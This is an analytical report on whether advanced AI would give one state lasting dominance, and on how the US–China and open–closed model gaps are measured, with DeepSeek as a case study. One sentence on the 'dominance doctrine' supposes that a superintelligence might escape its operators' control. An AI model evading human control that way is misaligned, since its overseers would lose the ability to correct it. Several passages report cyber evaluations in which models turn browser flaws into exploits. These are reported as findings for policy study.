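# The case that advanced AI is less exceptional for the balance of power than claimed

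## What is claimed about AI and national power, and what skeptics dispute

The balance of power is how military and economic strength is divided among states. Many people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to shift that balance more than any technology since nuclear weapons. Some also claim that the first state with sufficiently advanced AI would gain a lead no rival could close, so the lessons of earlier great-power politics would no longer apply. Skeptics of this stronger claim mostly accept that AI matters a great deal, but they doubt that the leading state will avoid the fate of earlier leaders, whose rivals copied them or combined against them.

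Political scientists describe the balance of power by its polarity, the number of states with top-rank power. A unipolar system has one, a bipolar system has two, and a multipolar system has several. A hegemon is a state so much stronger than the rest that it can set the rules for them. Weaker states often balance against a stronger one, either internally, by building up their own strength, or externally, by forming alliances.

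A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run such models. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, are public. Nobody can take such a model back after release, so open weights often come up in arguments about how long a lead in AI lasts.

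By the usual measures, the United States and China dominate AI today. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15 percent, according to Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* (2026). GPUs are the chips that do most AI work.

### From superintelligence to dominance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the strong claim "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A participant in Katja Grace's online reading group, in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), cited the definition on page 78 of the book as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom was asking whether a single project could gain such an advantage, which would be very hard for a small one. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. If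 its productivity rose a thousandfold, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and at ten thousandfold it would have a modest fraction of world output. A great power starts from a far larger base and needs a far smaller multiple, so the claim is easier to defend for states than for the companies Bostrom's readers had in mind.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that advanced AI could give a state a large military lead. In his scenario, AI systems take over AI research and soon produce superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the best humans. Its owner runs billions of copies as scientists and engineers, who complete decades of military research in a few years. He illustrates the value of such a lead with the 1991 Gulf War, in which he estimates that the US-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of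 Iraq's. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and well-prepared defenses, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

If superintelligence compresses a century of military progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years is worth 20 or 30 at the old pace, as much as the coalition had in the Gulf War. Aschenbrenner adds that in a rapid enough burst of self-improvement "a lead of mere months could be decisive". But for six months to be worth 20 years, progress would have to be 40 times as fast as before, and it would have to appear in finished weapons, which take time to test and manufacture. Aschenbrenner also extends the claim to nuclear deterrence, arguing that better sensors would find the submarines, tiny drones would sabotage the launchers, and robot factories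 would produce thousands of interceptors for every missile.

The Gulf War is only one case of a technological edge winning a war, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The United States had at least as large an edge in Afghanistan and left in 2021 with the Taliban back in power. Aschenbrenner grants that nobody knows the limits of science or the frictions that could slow progress, but he thinks a billion superintelligent scientists would get past them.

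Many researchers and company heads share his outlook. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects their statements and calls this outlook the dominance doctrine. In the paper's reconstruction, the leader finally uses its advantage to stop every other AI program, by threat or by force, which makes its dominance permanent. The doctrine also assumes that the operators of a superintelligence can keep it under control. People who reject that assumption expect everyone to lose, including whoever builds superintelligence first.

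### Four links that evidence can test

As an argument about states, the case for lasting dominance comes down to four links.

1. The lead is large: the leader's AI can do things of military or economic weight that the follower's cannot.
2. The lead lasts, because followers cannot copy it or because it feeds on itself.
3. The lead converts quickly into usable power, before the follower arrives.
4. The leader can deny rivals the inputs, above all advanced chips.

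Aschenbrenner does not assume that the United States can deny China the inputs to advanced AI. He argues that China can make good enough chips on an older manufacturing process, build power plants faster than the United States, and steal the rest. He estimates that American algorithms might be worth as much as a tenfold or even hundredfold larger computing cluster, but he argues that security at American labs is so poor that this advantage will be lost unless they tighten it. His essay warns that the United States could lose its lead, and people who cite it as a forecast of American dominance leave out the condition that the labs improve their security.

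The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the idea of denying compute partly to work on AI safety, including a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI that stressed compute as a factor. Around 2021 and 2022, the worry narrowed from misuse in general to China.

### Would the advances leak? Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

The debate over whether a lead in AI would last predates frontier models. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about it in blog posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that develops tools for improving its own tools and keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. He then asked why Douglas Engelbart's team, the closest real case, achieved so little of this. The team's whole purpose was to build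 tools that would help it build better ones. In 1968 it gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users, so no single team can hoard enough of them.

Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. Cumulative advantage, where past wins help a competitor win again, widens the gap. Information leaks, shared standards and dependence on one another's inputs narrow it. He then applied the list to history. The first successful form of life eliminated all trace of any others, but many competitors survived the rise of farming and industry. He thought this was mainly because information had come to leak much more easily.

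Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added several more. Among those he cared about most was recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. He compared it to a bond that pays $10 of interest each year. If the owner spends the interest, the total received grows linearly, *y* = *mt*. If the owner buys more bonds with it, growth is proportional to the current amount, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and is therefore exponential. He thought human science had so far worked like the first case, with the brain itself unchanged, while an AI that rewrote its own algorithms would work like the second. He expected such an AI to leap past everything else within weeks or hours. Hanson replied that economies are full of such loops, that the easiest gains come first, and that being able to write down a model of explosive growth is weak evidence that it will happen.

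Yudkowsky noted that most critics objected to the idea that AI progress would be fast, whereas his opponent Hanson objected to the idea that it would be local. Even explosive growth in AI capability makes no one a hegemon if it reaches every competitor at about the same time. Hanson expected worldwide jumps unless the barriers to sharing information turned out to be closer to the one between humans and chimpanzees than to those between early farmers or early industrialists.

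Neither man was writing about rival states, which can classify research, guard laboratories and forbid exports. Hanson's firms mostly lacked these means. Hanson listed "legal barriers" among the things that may stop competitors from sharing, so his framework has room for such measures, but the leak rate then depends partly on policy. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this a practical question in January 2025.

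### Graylin: no finish line

Hanson disputed the durability of a lead, while Alvin Graylin disputes all four links in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026). Graylin is an honorary senior fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis and, by his own account, spent 35 years helping American multinationals build technology businesses in China. That work gives him a close view of Chinese firms. It also depended on open trade between the two countries, which is relevant when he argues for fewer restrictions. He raises a similar concern about AI labs and their investors, who profit from talk of a decisive race.

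He mainly argues that the race has no finish line, because AI improves continuously along many dimensions, no threshold confers omnipotence, and competitors replicate what the leader does. The American nuclear monopoly, for example, lasted four years. He writes that the gap between American and Chinese frontier models fell from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three months while Washington was tightening its chip controls. He argues that the controls push China to make its own chips, though he says these are one or two generations behind and concedes that the controls might buy time in a war.

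The lack of a finish line weakens Aschenbrenner's argument less than Graylin supposes. The argument can hold without a threshold, as long as there is a period in which the leader improves much faster than anyone else and uses the gap before it closes. Graylin comes close to granting that such a period could exist. He writes that the advantage could disappear within weeks or months unless the United States launched an untested AI in an all-out first strike. He objects that retaliation would be devastating, but Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to prevent such retaliation.

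Graylin is more concrete about the difficulty of converting AI capability into power. Accrediting a model for American national-security use can take over 12 months, and he cites reports that planners of recent US operations against Iran used a model that was 20 months old. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, makes the same argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks. It argues that a state with AGI must still apply it to specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, which could sometimes prove unworkable. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument about economies, and Michael Horowitz and Alex Weisiger make it about armed forces.

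Slow conversion gives every follower warning, but it does not by itself cancel a lead. If the leader is three months ahead in models and both sides need 12 months to put a model into military service, the leader fields its model in month 12 and the follower fields an equal one in month 15, so the lead is still three months. If the follower needs only six months, it fields its model in month 9, three months before the leader. The lead in fielded power is the lead in models, plus the follower's conversion time, minus the leader's. Graylin claims that Chinese agencies face far fewer testing delays, and his case rests more on that comparison than on American slowness.

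### Why one broken link is not enough

An argument that needs all four links fails if any one of them breaks, but other routes to dominance may not need all four. Christiano, in the reading group, thought very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised the world. Short of that, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) disputed this second point in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He argued that dominance could come even in the world skeptics describe, where growth is continuous and spread over many projects, technology moves by trade and theft, and coalitions counterbalance the leader. If AI speeds up technological growth tenfold, a three-year lead is worth 30 years of progress at the old pace, and if it speeds up growth a hundredfold, a lead of 0.3 years is worth as much. Nations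 have won decisive advantages with 30-year leads, and a leader that hoards its innovations might keep an equivalent one. The argument fails if leaks also speed up tenfold or more, so it depends on the answer to Hanson's question.

A second route requires only a brief lead. If a state could use a few months' advantage to disable its rivals' AI programs with a cyberattack, it would make the lead last by force. A third route requires no lead in models. A country could use the same AI as everyone else, run far more of it, and outgrow its rivals over decades. Evidence that leads are short greatly weakens the case for Aschenbrenner's route but barely affects the case for this third one.

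### Eight worlds

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman offer a way to see which assumption an argument depends on. Sullivan was US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Feldman built AI systems in the US government. They ask whether AI progress leads to superintelligence or stays "bounded and jagged" (strong in some areas and weak in others, with limits that hold for a while), whether catching up is hard or easy, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Each question has two possible answers, so together they produce eight possible worlds.

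| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Between an arms race and a space race; the winner could gain enduring advantages |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | A unipolar moment for the United States, with no guarantee of permanence |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | All-out proliferation; resilience matters more than containment |
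| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A fleeting unipolar window |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | A grinding innovation race with lower stakes |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable American lead |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | A race to spread systems at home and abroad |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | AI resembles many past technologies |

Aschenbrenner writes about World One. Graylin thinks catching up is easy and that China is after practical uses, which fits World Eight, or World Four if superintelligence arrives. The two camps disagree most sharply about how easy it is to catch up. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power by 2035*, a Council on Foreign Relations survey published in July 2026, found a similar split in a wider group. Of more than 350 respondents, 54 percent expected the ability to build frontier models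 to spread to dozens of actors by 2035, and 46 percent expected it to stay with two or three. Only 10 percent gave answers near the middle of the scale. Even the 46 percent were not predicting a hegemon, since two or three actors could as easily mean a bipolar world.

The matrix has no axis for how long it takes to convert AI capability into power. Sullivan and Feldman write that with superintelligence even a narrow lead could be decisive, which assumes that the leader converts capability into power quickly. Someone persuaded by CNAS could give the World One answer on every axis and still reject the World One outcome. Sullivan and Feldman do say that each axis is a spectrum and that policy can shift where the world falls on it, for instance when export controls make catching up harder.

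"AI is very powerful" and "AI gives one state lasting dominance" are separate claims, and treating them as one is the most common mistake in this debate. In the table's Worlds Three and Four, superintelligence exists but no state has lasting dominance. Nuclear weapons were powerful enough to end a world war, and the Soviet Union had them four years later. People who make this mistake usually list astonishing capabilities and then conclude who will rule, without estimating how long a rival would need to get the same capabilities. Skeptics make it in reverse when they show that a lead is short and conclude that AI will not change much. Even if two states acquired superintelligence only three months apart, the world would be very different for both.

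## Measuring how far ahead the leader is

Published estimates put the best Chinese or open-weight models about six weeks to ten months behind the best American ones in 2026. The estimates differ mostly because people chose to measure different things.

A lead in months is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. Analysts usually estimate it by taking the score of a follower's model on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, and finding when one of the leader's models first scored at least as high. The follower's lag is the time between that date and the release of its own model.

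### Kimi K3.1 Pro, day by day

The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka applied this method to open-weight models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He used an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on a common scale. On November 4, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Its lag was 64 days, counted from the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first publicly available closed model to reach that score.

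By December 3 it was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed. Another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model, and Anthropic had raised the top score to 368 with Claude Fable 5.2. A lag measured this way grows by one day every day and drops when the follower releases something better. If a follower releases a model every 120 days, and each is 60 days behind on release, its lag climbs from 60 to 180 days between releases and averages 120, twice the release-day figure. Someone can therefore make the gap look small by quoting the lag on release day, or large by quoting it on the day before the next release.

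By Raschka's count, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind the leader at release and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. DeepSeek-R1 persuaded many people that China had caught up, but its lag was nearly twice that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open model that was 71 days behind when it came out six months earlier, in July 2024. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was 175 days behind at release. Among open-weight models, China was about three months ahead of the United States.

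Estimating how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level requires a forecast rather than a look back. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 extended trend lines and estimated that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 11 months after its April 2026 launch, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. Looking back from Kimi K3 gave a gap of only about five months. The forecast now looks somewhat long. Scaling01 rates Claude Fable 5 about level with Mythos Preview, and Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 on Raschka's index seven months after Mythos Preview's launch. But scaling01 was forecasting scores on a different index, so this is only a loose check.

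### The estimates side by side

Verdicts on a single model can differ widely because they rest on different tests, as happened with Kimi K3. The day after its launch in July 2026, Axios ran *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), reporting that K3 had beaten the best American models at front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). A week later, Xinmei Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models.

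Several groups measure the gap more systematically. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and has used it to compare open models with closed ones and Chinese models with American ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a separate estimate for cybersecurity. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, runs its own tests of Chinese models. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) covered cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis, uses 17 benchmarks.

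| Source | Who trails whom | Skills | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro behind public closed models | General | December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 behind American models | General, on two indexes | July 2026 | About 1.5 months, or 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch AI | Open behind closed | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open behind closed | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
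| Epoch AI | China behind the US | General | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open behind closed | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro behind American models | Five areas | April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 behind American models | Overall, and cyber alone | June 2026 | About 6 months, and about 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro behind closed models | Cyber | 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
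| *How far behind are open models?* | Open behind closed | Public tests, and private tests | 2026 | 4 to 6 months, and 8 to 10 |

### Public tests flatter the follower

A developer can train a model on the questions in a public benchmark, or on many similar ones, which can raise its score more than its ability. Private benchmarks make this harder. *How far behind are open models?* compares the two kinds by setting score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measuring how long after a closed model an open model crossed each one. The lag on private benchmarks was almost twice the lag on public ones.

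Some of that difference may have other causes. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies for Chinese models to keep the questions secret, and a faulty setup can lower the models' scores. OpenAI had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which could have raised the closed models' scores. These biases would exaggerate the gap on private tests, so its true size probably lies between the public and private figures.

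DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest example of how the measured lead depends on the test. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it was about level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier. It scored 96 or 97 percent on three sets of competition mathematics, close to the best American model. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

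CAISI combines such results with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)).

CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its ability scale, 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, a difference of 460 points, or about 14 times the odds. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. To get a lag in months, CAISI fits a straight line to each country's best models over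 time and measures the horizontal distance between the lines.

A single ability score describes DeepSeek V4 Pro poorly because the model is near the frontier in mathematics but far from it in abstract reasoning. Weighting the five areas differently would change the estimated lag. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* also objected that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap while Artificial Analysis finds a steady one, and that CAISI probably has a political agenda. That suspicion is reasonable, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek as proof that "American AI dominates" when NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced it in 2025.

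But CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores to rule out a faulty setup. It also reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In July it placed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, level with an American model released only six months earlier, a result that an agency trying to show a growing gap would have had no reason to publish. The estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro is eight months behind is credible for the skills CAISI tested. Whether the gap is widening is much less certain, because that finding depends on trend lines drawn through a few models, and GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier.

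### The gap depends on the skill

In late 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. It scored 89.3 percent on a broad test of knowledge, close to GPT-5's 89.8 percent. It scored 40 percent on a set of hacking challenges, compared with 73.5 percent for GPT-5.

The gap seems even wider on long tasks. AISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on short cyber tasks that each test a particular skill. It was nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may slightly underrate them.

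UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 on the same simulated attack in July 2026. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The evaluators also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. K3 never got arbitrary code to run on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. The evaluators had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the comparison doesn't reflect what ordinary customers can use. It is still suitable for questions of national power, since a government could probably obtain such a version.

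The joint test doesn't report a lag in months, but its figures can be used to estimate a rough minimum. K3 scored 32 percent on the Chrome flaws. GPT-5.5, released 84 days before K3, had scored about 41 percent in an earlier CAISI run, so K3 was at least 84 days behind. The two runs were not identical, as GLM-5.2's scores show: 21 percent in one and 24 percent in the other. K3's overall cyber rating also rests on this one benchmark, while other models' ratings rest on several.

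Results on long tasks should carry more weight in arguments about military or economic power, because a model's ability to build web pages that people like is a poor guide to whether it can run an operation for days.

### A percentage is not a length of time

Stanford University put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent in March 2026. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, as ChinaTechNews reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The analysts attributed the fall partly to GLM-5.2, which CAISI placed about six months behind, so a 6 percent gap and a six-month gap can describe the same model.

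Percentages mislead most on easy tests, where every good model scores near 100. On a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 95.5 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 90.4 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro made more than twice as many errors, though the scores differ by only about 5 points. On an index without a natural zero, such as the ECI, a percentage means even less. A model 8 points behind a leader at 158 is 5 percent behind. Adding 100 points to every score would cut that to 3 percent without changing any model.

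Percentage gaps in score also don't convert evenly into time. On Raschka's index in December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 8 percent below the top score and 93 days behind, while Ergo was 12 percent below and 177 days behind, so four more percentage points corresponded to almost three more months.

### What counts as catching up

Epoch AI's estimate for early 2026 has two parts: open models were four months behind, and they were 8 ECI points behind. These do not fit together at first sight. scaling01 calculates that OpenAI's models gain 14.3 points a year, and the frontier as a whole has been rising at about the same pace. At 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points takes

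8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

to cross.

Most of the difference comes from the rule for a match. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To test this, it recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores. It counted the open model as having caught up if that model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the runs, so a model with a slightly lower score could still qualify. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher, the lag rose from four months to six. Both rules are reasonable, but the lenient one gives the shortest lag the data plausibly allow, while the strict one is closer to what most readers would take "caught up" to mean.

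The rule for counting two models as equal also helps explain why Epoch AI's average lag is about three months for open models up to October 2025 but seven months for China over nearly the same period. For China, Epoch AI counted two models as equal only if they were within one point of each other. It also left out American open models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which closed the gap between open and closed models for a few weeks in 2024. Today nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights, so the two comparisons mostly involve the same models. If Chinese companies began to keep their best models closed, a measure of open models would miss them.

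Models with equal scores can also differ in cost. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost per task at $15.17 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, based on the developers' advertised prices. A country that can run twice as many copies of an equally good model has an advantage that isn't counted when the lead is measured in months.

### Models that nobody outside can test

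Look-back estimates compare released models, but laboratories finish models before they release them. The true lead in time is the measured lag plus the time the leader held back its model, minus the time the follower held back its own.

Claude Fable 5 became public on June 9, 2026, so a retrospective comparison of public models dates its level of ability to that day. But Mythos Preview, which has about the same ECI score by scaling01's estimate, launched for selected partners on April 7, and Anthropic's employees had a model of that name from February 24. Dating that level of ability to February instead of June moves it 105 days earlier. If a Chinese laboratory had held its matching model for 30 days before release, the lag measured from public releases would understate the true lag by 75 days. These dates are uncertain because the February version may not be the one launched in April.

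When leading laboratories delay releases for legal or safety reasons, followers can also seem to have caught up when they have not, because they are compared only with public models. In July 2026 scaling01 suspected that this explained much of the apparent success of Moonshot's Kimi K3, and predicted that talk of catching up would end once Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 came out. But on Raschka's index, at least, Moonshot caught up with Fable 5.1 in 64 days. The hidden lead was probably real but smaller than scaling01 supposed.

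A gap that appears to narrow when the leader has released nothing for months may be misleading. One check is to measure the gap again from the first credible report that a model existed, even if only employees could use it, and see how much the result changes. This second figure matters more for questions about states than for customers, because a government may get access to a model long before the public does.

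### When a steady lag hides a growing gap

The gap in capability is roughly the lag multiplied by the speed of progress. If the frontier rises by 14 ECI points a year, a follower four months behind trails by 4.7 points. If progress doubles to 28 points a year and the lag stays at four months, the gap grows to 9.3 points. The leader's advantage would have doubled, but there would be no change in the lag in months that headlines report.

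scaling01 reports that the length of software tasks a leading model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a person would need, doubles about every four months. If the doubling time is *T* and the follower is behind by *L*, the leader can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*T*) times as long as the follower can. With a lag of four months, that is twice as long, and it would be four times as long if the doubling time fell to two months.

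Kokotajlo's argument about short leads uses the same multiplication, so a skeptic cannot answer it just by showing that the lag is three months. Some laboratories already report that their own models are speeding up their research.

Measuring the lead in months can also overstate the leader's advantage. If progress slows by half, a follower that stays 8 points behind goes from seven months behind to fourteen, though it is no weaker relative to the leader than before. The lead should be measured in months to estimate how long rivals have to prepare, and on a capability scale to estimate what the leader could do to them today.

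### Stating a lead so that others can check it

Readers cannot check the claim that "China is three months behind." A more precise claim would be: "On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index that a publicly available closed model first reached 93 days earlier." This version specifies the models, the test, the date and what counts as a match, and it excludes unreleased models. Anyone who doubts it can repeat the calculation, or use a private test of long tasks instead and see how much the result changes.

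Measuring how the gap has changed requires the same test and the same rule at the start and the end. Graylin writes that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 12–14 months to 2–3 months. His starting figure fits the longest gap Epoch AI found, which was the 14 months before a Chinese model passed GPT-4, in May 2024. His final figure fits release-day results on public indexes, such as the 95-day gap for Kimi K3. Using the same measure throughout would probably show a smaller fall. AISI used its own cyber tests throughout and found that the lag of open models fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026.

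## How AI leads are lost: DeepSeek and after

Followers stay within months of the frontier partly because the leader has already done much of their work. They can read its published methods, download its models, train on its models' answers, hire its staff or steal its files. Training also gets cheaper every year, and once a leader announces a result, its rivals know it is possible. DeepSeek benefited from several of these advantages in the winter of 2024–25, and the US government accused Moonshot AI of abusing one of them in 2026.

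### The channels, and the price of closing them

A published method lets a rival skip the experiments that led to it. Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017, and DeepSeek's models still use it. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the term "compute multiplier" for an improvement that gives the same result with less computing power. He wrote that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and occasionally about 10. A company that kept three twofold improvements secret would need only an eighth of its rivals' compute to train an equally good model.

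Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use it and train it further without paying for its original training. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy some of the stronger model's abilities. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) describes the classic form, in which the weaker "student" learns from the probabilities that the "teacher" gives to each possible next word, such as 90 percent for one and 8 percent for another. A rival that pays for access to a closed model usually sees only the text, so it collects many questions and answers and trains its own model on them. Both methods provide worked solutions that the rival would otherwise have to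 buy from human experts or produce itself. The student learns little about skills that the teacher never displays, so distillation is better for catching up than for overtaking.

Researchers who change employers take with them knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. This matters because chips alone are not enough. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that training a model on a large amount of compute is a hard engineering problem that takes talented people. Companies that are behind also lose people. The author list of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, marks five contributors as having left the team.

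Thieves can take a model because the file is small. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up 2.8 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Stolen weights give the thief today's model but not the knowledge to build the next one, so stolen research notes may be worth more in the long run.

A follower benefits from falling training costs even if it copies nothing specifically from the leader. Costs fall because chips deliver more computation per dollar and better algorithms need less computation. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* cites an earlier finding that, between 2012 and 2019, better algorithms cut the computation needed to match the image classifier AlexNet by 97.7 percent.

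Knowing that something works is valuable because most research ideas fail. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI hid the reasoning from users, but its rivals now knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later.

| Channel | How a leader or its government can close it | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Stop publishing, or classify the research | Outsiders no longer improve the methods, and researchers who want to publish may leave |
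| Downloadable weights | Keep future weights private | Fewer people abroad build on the country's models |
| Distillation | Block suspicious accounts or whole countries, or sell no access at all | Honest customers lose access; selling nothing gives up the revenue |
| Staff who move | Secrecy contracts, limits on joining foreign rivals | Harder recruitment, especially of foreigners |
| Theft | Isolated networks, vetting, guarded buildings | Slower research |
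| Falling training cost | Withhold new methods and chips; this works only in part | Lost chip sales, while rivals still make improvements of their own |
| Knowledge that it is possible | Conceal the result itself | No customers, fewer investors, and no effect on rivals who don't know of it |

A company that depends on selling its model can't hide what the model does, and it can limit but not prevent distillation, in which rivals train their own models on its outputs. A secret government program could block nearly all the ways a lead is lost except falling costs. The speed at which commercial leads have disappeared is therefore weak evidence of how long a secret state lead would last. But a state that chose secrecy would give up much of the money and talent that private companies now bring in.

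### What DeepSeek built

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model with many specialized parts that uses only a few of them at a time. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), so it needs about as much computation per token as a far smaller model. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

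DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which US rules allowed Nvidia to sell to China until October 2023. The H800 has slower links to other chips than the version Nvidia sold elsewhere. The company's engineers wrote software that kept the chips computing while data moved between them, and did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones.

DeepSeek reported its costs in GPU hours. A GPU hour is one chip running for one hour. The main training took 2.664 million GPU hours, or about 54 days on the whole cluster. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and the final stage, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, the total of 2.788 million hours comes to $5.576 million.

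The $5.6 million covers only V3's final training run. It excludes the cost of owning the chips and, as the report states, the cost of earlier research and of experiments with the design, algorithms and data. Amodei cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, worth about $1 billion. If so, the cluster that trained V3 was 4 percent of DeepSeek's stock, and the stock cost about 180 times as much as the training run. People who set the $5.6 million against the billions that American companies spend were comparing one training run with a whole company's budget.

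The figure is plausible for what it measures. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3's size and number of training tokens and predicted about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. Outsiders can check the model's size from its weights, but they have to trust DeepSeek on the number of tokens.

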